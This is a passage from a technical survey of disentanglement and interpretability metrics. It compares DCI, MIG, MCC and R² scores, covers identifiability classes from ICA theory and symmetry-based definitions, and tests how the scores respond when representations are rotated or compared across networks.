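| Complement | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
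| Redundancy | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Contraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

All four modular functions get the maximum of 1.00 on all five modularity scores, and no other function does, as the theorem implies. But three informative functions score below 1 on some or all of the informativeness scores. "Entanglement" and the squared codes lose points in the error columns because the probes were linear, and in the contraction columns because both functions bring some points closer together. For the contraction function, the probes recover the factors perfectly, but its maximum contraction score is 0.18, the same as for the constant encoder, which destroys all information. Its mean contraction score is 0.49, lower than the 0.83 for random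 codes. A user who relied on mean contraction alone could reject a perfect encoder because of its units.

Nothing guarantees that the worst representations score near 0. Under squared error, the constant encoder gets 0.90 for informativeness, because the best guess for each factor is its mean, which leaves an error equal to the factor's variance of 0.1, and $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. The heavily mixed "entanglement" function gets 0.96 for modularity under the variance. These scores violate the calibration that Carbonneau and colleagues ask for, whereas the DCI scores are at or near 0 for constant and random codes. The order of imperfect representations also depends on the measure used. "Duplicate" scores higher than "rotation" under the radius, 0.24 to 0.22, but lower under the variance, 0.67 to 0.80.

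The two families of scores also differ on the constant encoder's modularity. The translated scores give it 1.00, since a code that never changes depends on at most one factor, while DCI disentanglement gives it 0.00. Zhang and Sugiyama accept the 1.00 and argue that a separate score should detect that the encoder is useless.

"Duplicate" fails Zhang and Sugiyama's definition of modularity but gets 1.00 on DCI disentanglement, and both results are correct. DCI disentanglement scores codes individually, and each of the seven codes equals one factor. The definition applies to groups of codes, and the group that belongs to the first factor contains all three factors. The copies do lower DCI completeness. A hand calculation with two factors shared equally by two codes each, and the third by three codes, gives 0.57, close to the reported 0.59. The same explanation applies to "complement". An auditor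 therefore needs to know whether a score evaluates single codes or groups of codes before comparing it with another.

Some entries for the older scores do not follow from the scores' published formulas. In "duplicate", every factor has at least two identical codes, so the gap between the best two codes is zero and MIG should be 0, not 1.00. The FactorVAE score uses a majority-vote classifier, which should learn a reordered matching as easily as any other, so "misalignment" should get 1.00, not 0.00. The implementations probably differ from the originals, so these two columns are weak evidence about MIG and FactorVAE.

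The translated scores can also be much faster to compute. On one collection of car images, each took less than 3 seconds, while the DCI scores took 897.

Metrics disagree most clearly about what a perfect score means on "Misalignment", a function that returns the three factors unchanged but in a different order. Its three DCI scores are all 1.00, consistent with Eastwood and Williams's ideal, which allows any order. Zhang and Sugiyama assign each code to a factor beforehand, and their variance score for the function is 0.74, lower than the 0.78 for random codes. They acknowledge that the assignment is often unknown in practice and leave the search for the best one to future work.

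## Choosing which transformations a score should ignore

Some scores ignore the order of the codes, as the DCI scores do on "misalignment". Every score ignores some transformations, whether or not its designers specified them. Identifiability theory offers a way to specify them, as a list of the changes to the factors that still count as full recovery.

### Recovery up to a class

The composition $f \circ g$ applies the generator $g$ and then the encoder $f$, so it maps factors to codes. In the definition Joshi and colleagues use, an encoder identifies the factors *up to a class* $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations if $f \circ g = h$ for some $h$ in $\mathcal{G}$. Three classes are standard. Our example is an object that is one standard deviation more elongated than average and two standard deviations redder, so $z = (1, 2)$.

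- **Permutation-and-rescaling:** $h(z) = PDz$, where $P$ reorders the entries and $D$ multiplies each by a nonzero constant. The codes $(-3z_2,\ 0.5z_1)$ belong here and equal $(-6,\ 0.5)$ for this object.
- **Elementwise:** $h(z) = (h_1(z_{\pi(1)}), \dots, h_d(z_{\pi(d)}))$, where $\pi$ is a reordering and each $h_j$ is smooth and invertible. The codes $(e^{z_2},\ z_1 + z_1^3)$ equal about $(7.39,\ 2)$.
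- **Affine:** $h(z) = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible. The codes $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_2 + 4)$ equal $(3,\ 6)$.

The permutation-and-rescaling class lies inside both the affine class and the class of maps in which each code depends on a single factor. Neither of these larger classes contains the other, since $e^{z_2}$ is not affine and $z_1 + z_2$ depends on two factors. They share only the maps that reorder, rescale and add constants. Recovering the factors up to a larger class of maps is a weaker claim. For example, an encoder that recovers them up to an affine map may still mix shape and colour in every code.

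All three classes assume as many codes as factors, which rarely holds for a sparse autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues therefore require only that some subset of the codes, equal in number to the recovered factors, recovers those factors up to the class, whatever the other codes contain. By this definition, the codes (shape, colour, shape XOR colour) identify both factors, although the third code breaks compactness. Their printed formula, $\pi_T \circ f \circ g = \pi_S \circ h$, is looser than their explanation. It selects coordinates after applying $h$, so the single code $z_1 + z_2$ would count as recovering shape up to an affine map, because it is the first coordinate of the invertible map $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_2)$. Their explanation excludes this case because it allows the codes to mix only the factors they recover.

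### Matching the score to the claim

Let $S$ be a score with a best value of 1, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class that a researcher claims. The matching rule is that

$$S(z, h(z)) = 1 \ \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{G}, \qquad S(z, h(z)) < 1 \ \text{ for every } h \notin \mathcal{G}.$$

A score gives false negatives if it violates the equality and false positives if it violates the inequality. Joshi and colleagues match both versions of MCC with the permutation-and-rescaling class, the Spearman version with the elementwise class as well, and linear $R^2$ with the affine class. DCI disentanglement is also designed to measure whether each code captures one factor, but its value depends on the probe.

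For two independent standard normal factors, the scores can be calculated by hand:

| Codes | Smallest class that contains them | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | Linear $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-3z_2,\ 0.5z_1$ | permutation-and-rescaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1^3,\ z_2^3$ | elementwise | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $z_1 + z_2,\ z_2$ | affine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |

Suppose a theorem guarantees recovery up to an affine map, and the encoder produces the codes in the last row. These codes satisfy the guarantee exactly, but a researcher who reports MCC will see 0.85 and conclude that something went wrong. If the claim is instead that each code captures one factor, $R^2 = 1$ is a false positive for the same codes. The cubed codes show that Spearman MCC is too lenient for a claim of recovery up to rescaling, and that Pearson MCC and $R^2$ are too strict for a claim of recovery up to an elementwise transformation.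 More samples don't fix these mismatches, because the values are already those for infinite data.

Every score should equal 1 in the first row, whatever the claim, because all three classes contain those codes. Joshi and colleagues call a failure there an intrinsic calibration defect. Choosing the right class is not sufficient, because correlated factors can still raise MCC and lower DCI disentanglement.

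### Where the classes come from

Each class consists of the transformations that some theorem leaves undetermined. The permutation-and-rescaling class comes from linear independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors and looks for a linear map that makes the codes independent again. Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian, as *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts. This is because two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian, as *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains. If shape and colour were uniform between −1 and 1, the codes at 45 degrees would be uncorrelated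 but not independent, because $c_1$ reaches its maximum only when both factors equal 1, and then $c_2$ must be 0. In the running example both factors are Gaussian, so testing for independence cannot rule out the codes at 45 degrees.

With nonlinear mixing the clue disappears for every distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 by generalising a construction that Darmois had published in the early 1950s. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates it as a recursion. Given codes $y_1, \dots, y_m$ that are already independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a further observed variable $X$ with value $x$, set

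$$y_{m+1} = \Pr(X \le x \mid y_1, \dots, y_m).$$

This replaces $x$ with its rank among the cases that share the same earlier codes. The rank is uniformly distributed whatever those codes are, so it is independent of them.

For example, let the observed variables be $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ the standard normal factors of the running example. Then $x_1$ has variance 2. Given $x_1$, the variable $x_2$ is normal with mean $x_1/2$ and variance $1/2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, we get

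$$y_1 = \Phi\Big(\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}\Big), \qquad y_2 = \Phi\Big(\frac{x_2 - x_1/2}{\sqrt{1/2}}\Big) = \Phi\Big(\frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}\Big).$$

These are the running example's codes at 45 degrees, each transformed to have a uniform distribution. They are independent, and each blends shape and colour equally. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the construction gives independent codes even if the original factors were dependent, so independence is weak evidence that the codes recover those factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that the codes can be transformed individually to match the distributions of the original factors exactly.

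There are also infinitely many such solutions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives the rest by composing the first one with any volume-preserving map of the unit cube onto itself. For example, the map $(y_1, y_2) \mapsto (y_1,\ y_1 + y_2 \bmod 1)$ sends $(0.3, 0.9)$ to $(0.3, 0.2)$. The second code stays uniform for every value of the first, so the two remain independent. This map has a jump, but smooth ones exist too. One rotates each point of the square around the centre by an angle that decreases smoothly with distance from the centre and reaches zero before the edge.

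To recover factors from a nonlinear mixture, a method must therefore assume more than independent factors. It may use an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or class label, that makes the factors independent once its value is known. It may instead assume that the mixing is sparse, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does. Most theorems of this type guarantee recovery only up to the elementwise class, though that paper also gives conditions for recovery up to rescaling. The elementwise class is a natural limit because transforming each factor separately keeps independent factors independent.

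The affine class has a different origin. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that predict a target $y$, such as the next word, from an input $x$ by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the learned representation, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the target. (This $g$ is not the generator.) Suppose a second model, with $f^*$ and $g^*$, makes exactly the same predictions. Dividing the probabilities of two targets $y_A$ and $y_B$ cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms gives

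$$\big(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B)\big)^\top f^*(x).$$

The differences for $M$ such pairs of targets form the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L^*$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = A f^*(x)$ with one fixed invertible matrix $A$. The invertibility requirement is called the *diversity condition*. With $K$ fixed classes it requires $K \ge M + 1$, so a classifier with ten classes can satisfy it for at most nine dimensions. Roeder and colleagues, who named the condition, list BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models of this form.

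The predictions alone can determine $f$ at most up to a linear transformation, because replacing $f$ by $Af$ and $g$ by $(A^{-1})^\top g$ leaves every probability unchanged. The theorem also compares two models with each other, not with the true factors, so both models could blend shape and colour. Showing that the models recover the true factors requires a further assumption, for example that those factors generate the targets through a formula of the same form.

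### What scores without known factors cannot detect

Independence fails as a test because a mixed copy of the factors can have exactly their distribution. Theorem 1 of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* is a sharp version of this. For any two or more independent factors with a density, it establishes infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere every coordinate of $f(z)$ changes with every factor. (Here $f$ acts on the factors and is not an encoder.)

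The proof first replaces each factor with its cumulative probability, which is uniform, and then with the matching value of a standard normal variable. It multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation. The vector is still standard normal, as in the running example, but every coordinate now mixes all the factors. The proof then undoes the first two steps. If shape and colour are uniform between 0 and 1, the point $(0.84, 0.50)$ becomes about $(1, 0)$, rotates to $(0.71, -0.71)$, and returns as $(0.76, 0.24)$. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many such functions.

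*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* calls the theorem a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The 2018 article claims novelty only for the explicit construction of complete entanglement. An auditor needs that construction because it produces a counterexample on demand.

Let $U$ be a score computed only from the distribution of the data and the distribution of the codes. One encoder returns the true factors $z$, and another returns a mixed copy $f(z)$. Both distributions are the same for the two encoders, so $U$ is too. If $U$ is perfect for the true factors, it is also perfect for the mixed copy, which breaks the matching rule for the permutation-and-rescaling and elementwise classes.

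The problem remains even if a score also uses which image goes with which codes, as reconstruction error does. Suppose the same encoder is used in two worlds. In the first, the factors are $z$ and the generator is $g$. In the second, the factors are $\hat z = f(z)$ and the generator is $g \circ f^{-1}$. Both worlds produce the same images with the same frequencies, and the encoder assigns each image the same codes, so any score computed from images and codes has the same value in both. But if the codes match the factors one to one in the first world, they thoroughly mix the factors in the second.

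The argument assumes that the generator could be any invertible function. If we know that the generator is linear and that the factors are not Gaussian, Comon's theorem shows that the independence of the codes is a valid test. A score can therefore work without known factors, but only to the extent that its assumptions about the generator are true. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained over 14,000 models on eight data sets for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

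### Using changes as well as distributions

A distribution doesn't describe how a data point changes when a single factor is varied. Qiu (2022), in *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, bases a definition on these changes. Qiu assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions, called a *manifold*, and treats disentangled codes as local coordinates on it. A factor is a rule $F(t, p)$ that gives the data point reached from $p$ after a change of amount $t$. Successive changes must add, so dimming a portrait by 10 lumens twice must give the same picture as dimming it once by 20.

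Some sets of factors are then impossible to disentangle. Qiu proves that factors whose directions of change are linearly independent can serve as local coordinates if and only if they *commute*, meaning that the order of the changes does not matter. Take a portrait whose nose is at the point $(1, 0)$. Shifting it right by 1 and then rotating it a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the origin moves the nose to $(0, 2)$. Rotating first and then shifting moves it to $(1, 1)$. No encoder can give this rotation and this shift separate codes, so a score should not penalise an encoder for failing to.

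This partly answers the impossibility argument. If we observe the knobs, we can tell the two imaginary worlds apart, since turning the shape knob moves one code in the first and several in the second. But commuting alone does not single out the right knobs, so the information that selects shape and colour comes from whoever supplies the knobs. Raising shape and colour together commutes with raising shape while lowering colour, so these blends pass the test too. Qiu accepts this limit, calls the choice among meaningful coordinate systems arbitrary, and studies only what they have in common.

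### Whether single axes matter

Researchers also disagree on whether a good representation needs each factor to lie along a single code. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, say that it does not. Their definition starts from a *group* of transformations, a set of changes that can be combined and undone. In their example, an object moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and its colour moves around a circle of hues. The group splits into three subgroups, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if the encoder is equivariant and the space of codes divides into three subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays fixed under the other two.

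A subspace may have any number of dimensions and need not line up with the codes, so the running example satisfies the definition at every angle. At 45 degrees, a change of shape moves the codes along $(0.71, -0.71)$ and a change of colour moves them along $(0.71, 0.71)$. These are separate lines, even though each code responds to both factors. More generally, if a representation meets the definition, so does any invertible linear transformation of it, because the transformation keeps separate subspaces separate. A score that follows the definition must therefore ignore linear mixing of the codes, which MCC is built to detect.

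Cyclic factors are the best argument for this freedom. With four positions on the wrap-around grid, we can write them as $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, so that each step to the right is a quarter-turn. Higgins and colleagues call a representation *linear disentangled* if all the changes act as linear maps, which here requires two codes for one factor. The argument for single axes is practical. A subspace spread across hundreds of codes doesn't help a person who inspects latents one at a time, and a probe with $k = 1$ can't use it.

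The definition also depends on how the group is split, and Higgins and colleagues concede that some splits are undesirable. Suppose there are four horizontal positions and four hues. The group of sixteen changes can be split into changes of position and changes of hue. It can be split just as validly into steps to the right and steps that move right and shift the hue at once. Under the second split, a subspace for "position minus hue" counts as disentangled, even though it mixes the two factors. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting, but they leave the method to future work.

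Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear version into a score, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$, for which 0 is best. Suppose that each image $x_n$ comes from a base image through a known transformation $g_n$, and that $\rho(g_n)$ is the linear map that should represent it among the codes. Undo each transformation in the space of codes and measure how far apart the results lie. With $h$ now standing for the encoder, this is

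$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\rho(g_n)^{-1}h(x_n) - \bar m\big\|^2, \qquad \bar m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho(g_n)^{-1}h(x_n).$$

For the four positions on the circle, undoing the quarter-turns brings every point back to $(1, 0)$, so the value is 0. For an encoder that places the positions along a line, at $(-1.5, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$, the value is 0.75. The full score is the smallest value over all $\rho$ that respect the split. Rotating the codes does not change this score, because a rotated $\rho$ is also permitted.

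On images with two cyclic factors, standard methods such as the β-VAE scored badly on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$. Methods designed for symmetry scored well on it but low on MIG and SAP. Tonnaer and colleagues expected these low scores because a cyclic factor needs two codes. Under the matching rule, the low scores are false negatives for a claim about subspaces but correct for a claim about single codes.

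$\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ requires knowing how to transform the factors instead of knowing the factors themselves, and its practical version handles only rotations in a plane. Tonnaer and colleagues did not try it on the traditional benchmarks because those lack a clear group structure. They also report that *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) proved that unlabelled observations are not enough to learn such representations.

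### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, extend this approach from disentanglement to interpretability in general. They argue that existing definitions cannot be tested, and they hypothesise that four symmetries are sufficient:

- **Inference equivariance:** translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
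- **Information invariance:** a much smaller set of variables keeps all the information that the input has about the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** translation preserves meaning, so that "black" and "noir" pick out the same objects.
- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a family that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

In the running example, information invariance cannot determine the angle, because mutual information is the same under any invertible transformation of the codes. Whether inference equivariance can determine it depends on whether the translation may combine codes. If it may, it can rotate them back to shape and colour, so every angle passes. If it must handle each code separately, a user who thinks in terms of shape and colour can follow the codes only when each carries one factor.

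Concept closure depends in the same way on which sentences the user may form. At 45 degrees, "more elongated than average" picks out the same objects as "$c_1$ is greater than $c_2$", but no sentence about a single code does. Structural invariance comes closest to settling which transformations a score should ignore, but the result depends on the user. Someone who reasons with linear formulas can work with any affine change of the codes, since a linear formula stays linear up to a constant, but someone who reasons with rules about one variable at a time needs the axes preserved. Barbiero and colleagues take the user's family of models as given, so their symmetries provide a way to test a class once someone has chosen it, but choosing it requires a description of the user.

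## Testing a score by rotating the representation

A rotation redistributes information among the codes without adding or removing any, and it preserves all distances and angles between code vectors. The test is to multiply every code vector by a rotation matrix $Q$, with the data and factors held fixed, and compute the score again. Except for rotations that only reorder codes or flip their signs, every rotation is in the affine class but not in the permutation-and-rescaling class. The matching rule therefore requires a score for single codes to fall and a score for an affine claim to stay the same.

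### The two-factor example at 10, 30 and 45 degrees

**MCC.** All factors and codes in the running example have variance 1, so the correlation between a factor and a code is the factor's coefficient in that code. Shape has correlation $\cos\theta$ with the first code and $-\sin\theta$ with the second, and colour has correlations $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. For rotations up to 45 degrees, the best pairing matches shape with the first code and colour with the second, so $\text{MCC} = \cos\theta$, which is 0.985 at 10 degrees, 0.866 at 30 degrees and 0.707 at 45 degrees.

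**DCI disentanglement.** Take a linear probe and use the absolute weights as importances. The exact prediction of shape is $c_1\cos\theta - c_2\sin\theta$, with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and colour has the same two weights in the opposite order. After scaling, each code places a share $p = \cos\theta/(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$ of its importance on one factor and the remainder on the other, and

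$$D = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At 10 degrees, the weights are 0.985 and 0.174, so $p = 0.85$, the entropy is 0.61 bits and $D = 0.39$. At 30 degrees, $p = 0.63$ and $D = 0.05$. At 45 degrees, $p = 0.5$ and $D = 0$.

**Information gap.** Two jointly normal variables with correlation $r$ share $-\tfrac12\ln(1 - r^2)$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The first code therefore carries $-\ln\sin\theta$ nats about shape and the second carries $-\ln\cos\theta$, and the gap is

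$$-\ln\sin\theta + \ln\cos\theta = \ln\cot\theta.$$

The gap is $1.751 - 0.015 \approx 1.74$ nats at 10 degrees, $0.693 - 0.144 \approx 0.55$ at 30 degrees, and 0 at 45 degrees. It grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. Dividing by the factor's entropy, as MIG does, doesn't keep the gap below 1, because a standard normal factor has a differential entropy of 1.42 nats and the normalised gap at 10 degrees would be 1.22. Splitting every variable at zero restores the 0-to-1 scale. Shape and the first code then fall on opposite sides of zero with probability $\theta/180$, or 1 in 18 at 10 degrees, and MIG is 0.68, 0.27 and 0 at the three angles.

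**Linear $R^2$.** The inverse rotation recovers both factors exactly at every angle, so $R^2$ stays at 1.

| Angle | MCC | DCI disentanglement | Information gap (nats) | MIG, split at zero | Linear $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | unbounded | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.39 | 1.74 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MCC, DCI disentanglement and both versions of the gap all pass the test, but they fall at very different rates. MCC barely changes at small angles, because $\cos\theta$ is about $1 - \theta^2/2$ when $\theta$ is small and in radians. After one degree of rotation, MCC is still 0.9998, while DCI disentanglement has dropped to 0.87. At ten degrees they are 0.985 and 0.39, so readers will probably think the encoder is almost perfect if they see MCC and poor if they see DCI disentanglement, although both scores describe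 the same codes.

Part of the steep fall comes from the convention used to measure importance. If we measure importance by squared weights, which here are the shares of each factor's variance that the codes account for, DCI disentanglement becomes 0.80, 0.19 and 0. Zhang and Sugiyama's version of the score gave 0.40 for a random rotation of three factors, but we can infer little about the angle from that number unless we know how they measured importance.

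The lowest MCC that a rotation can give depends on the number of factors. With two factors, it is 0.707. If four codes each mix four factors in equal parts, MCC is 0.5, and with sixteen codes and factors it is 0.25. An MCC of about 0.7 is therefore the worst possible result for two rotated factors but far from the worst for sixteen.

Continuing the rotation to 90 degrees is useful because the codes are then the factors again, with their order swapped and one sign reversed. MCC and DCI disentanglement return to 1 at that angle. A score that doesn't return to its original value depends on the order or sign of the codes, and the auditor should find out which.

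### Comparisons that may ignore rotation

A researcher comparing whole representations may want to know whether two networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, whatever their individual units do. A score used for this comparison would be defective if it changed when a representation was rotated.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is a standard tool for it. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks, with one row per input, one column per unit, and every column shifted to mean zero. The linear version is

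$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the first network replaces $X$ by $XQ$. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so all three terms keep their values. If we compare the factors of the running example with the codes, the numerator is $2\cos^2\theta + 2\sin^2\theta = 2$ and the denominator is $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 2$, so CKA is 1 at every angle.

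*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lists canonical correlation analysis, representational similarity analysis and the Procrustes distance as popular comparisons that are unaffected by rotation. The usual defence of this invariance is that the next layer's weights can absorb any change of basis. Khosla and Williams object that networks apply functions such as ReLU to each unit separately, which may favour some axes over others.

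They also give a case where ignoring rotation hides a difference between brain pathways. They compared four networks trained to recognise objects with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Linear prediction of the brain responses, which ignores any invertible linear mixing of the network's units, gave a similar ranking in all three high-level visual pathways. Their own measure, which matches single units, showed a better fit in the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different axis-sensitive method, with clear agreement in the ventral pathway and much weaker agreement in the lateral and dorsal ones. It is encouraging that these results fit what neuroscientists expected, but nobody has an independent record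 of how similar the networks and pathways really are.

### Full probes and sparse probes

A probe can be a test of single codes or of the whole representation, depending on how many codes it may use. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a proof of two lines for the whole-representation case. Let a linear probe predict $a^\top c$ from the codes $c$, and let the rotated codes be $c' = Q^\top c$. Choose the new weights $a' = Q^\top a$. Then

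$$a'^\top c' = a^\top Q Q^\top c = a^\top c,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. For every probe on the old codes there is a probe on the new ones with identical predictions, so the best achievable accuracy is the same.

The result also holds with a ridge penalty, which is based on the sum of the probe's squared weights, because $a'$ and $a$ have the same length. It doesn't hold with a lasso penalty, which uses the sum of the absolute weights instead. To read shape from the unrotated codes, the probe needs the weights $(1, 0)$, whose absolute values sum to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, it needs $(0.71, -0.71)$, and the sum rises to 1.41.

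Rotation can change the accuracy of a probe restricted to $k$ codes, since $a'$ may need more than $k$ nonzero weights even when $a$ needed only one. Suppose the concept is "more elongated than average", or $z_1 > 0$. A linear probe is always right if it uses both codes, but if it uses only the better one, it is right with probability $1 - \theta/180$, which is 94 per cent at 10 degrees, 83 per cent at 30 and 75 per cent at 45.

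Rotation can also raise the accuracy of a sparse probe. If $a$ is the best linear probe for a concept, some rotation aligns the first axis with $a$, and a probe on that one code is then as accurate as the full probe. A high score at $k = 1$ therefore depends on the choice of axes, while the score at $k = m$ shows only whether the concept is linearly readable from the whole representation.

Gupte and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe gave diverging results in a real model. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and trained a control on the same amount of real text. They adapted a sparse autoencoder to each generation and tested it on 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, using probes on the top one, two or five latents or on all of them. Probes on the top few latents fell further behind the control over the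 generations, with the largest loss for probes on a single latent, and adapting the autoencoder didn't fix this. Probes on all latents stayed close to the control.

A rotation would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that one occurred. The proof is for a linear autoencoder, whereas the latents of a real SAE are mostly zero, and rotating them would destroy that sparsity. The effect also didn't replicate on a second model, Gemma-2-2B, where adaptation largely repaired the sparse probes. Each lineage came from a single training run.

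### Early rotations of real networks

The rotation tests the score in the running example because we know which axes are right. The same experiment becomes a test of the network when we apply it to a trained network, where we don't know the right axes. If rotation lowers the score, then the score is sensitive to axes and the network's own (*native*) axes differ from random ones. If the score doesn't change, we can't tell whether the native axes are arbitrary or the score fails to detect that they aren't.

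Two early experiments gave opposite results. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, because people could find a common theme within each set.

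In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues assessed units using human labels instead of visual impressions. They compared the region of an image where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled as a particular object, part, material or colour, and counted the concepts that at least one unit matched well enough. Rotating the layer at random lowered this count, and larger rotations lowered it further.

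The results are compatible. An observer who looks at a few extreme images will often find a theme in them, so this method fails the rotation test as a score, whether or not the network's native axes are arbitrary. Matches against fixed labels are less likely to occur by chance, so the drop in their number after rotation is better evidence that the native axes are not arbitrary, though only with respect to the labelled concepts.

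### Matching units across networks

Comparing separately trained networks requires no labels. If two networks learn similar units, their axes are unlikely to be arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that some features reappeared reliably, but groups of units generally covered the same subspaces while the individual axes inside them differed.

Khosla and Williams made the comparison more exact with *soft matching*, which extends one-to-one matching to networks of different sizes. For networks with $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, the score is

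$$s(X, Y) = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where the entries of $P$ are non-negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of single units to the same inputs. We can think of each unit in the first network as a warehouse with an equal share of goods to send, and each unit in the second as one with an equal share to receive. With equal sizes the best plan pairs the units one to one, and $s$ is the average correlation of the pairs.

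A simpler method, *semi-matching*, drops the limit on each column and matches every unit to its most similar partner, even if that partner is already taken. Suppose one network has three units, another has three unrelated units, and a third has all six. Semi-matching from each small network to the large one gives a score of 1, although the small networks have nothing in common. Soft matching gives 0.5 for each, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

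For the factors and codes of the running example, soft matching equals $\cos\theta$, the same as MCC up to 45 degrees. Past 45 degrees the two scores differ because soft matching keeps the sign of each correlation. At 90 degrees the swapped pair contributes $1$ and $-1$, so soft matching is 0 while MCC is 1. Keeping the sign makes sense for ReLU units, whose outputs can't be negative, but it produces a false negative under the permutation-and-rescaling class.

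Khosla and Williams rotate a network gradually by drawing a random rotation $Q$ and applying its fractional power $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If $Q$ turned a plane by 40 degrees, $Q^{1/4}$ would turn it by 10. They compared image classifiers that differed in their random starting point, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Similarity was highest on the native axes and declined as $\alpha$ grew in all three comparisons, in both early and late layers. The effect can be seen in the first layer of AlexNet, another image classifier, where many of the 64 filters are edge detectors but hardly any are after a random rotation.

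Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to recordings from several brain systems. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The axes also required fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and they generalised better under biologically realistic constraints.

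In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, adding a soft-matching term to the training objective that pushed one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because soft matching also responds to the overall geometry. A network that avoids the reference's axes may also have to avoid its useful distances between images.

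### Language models

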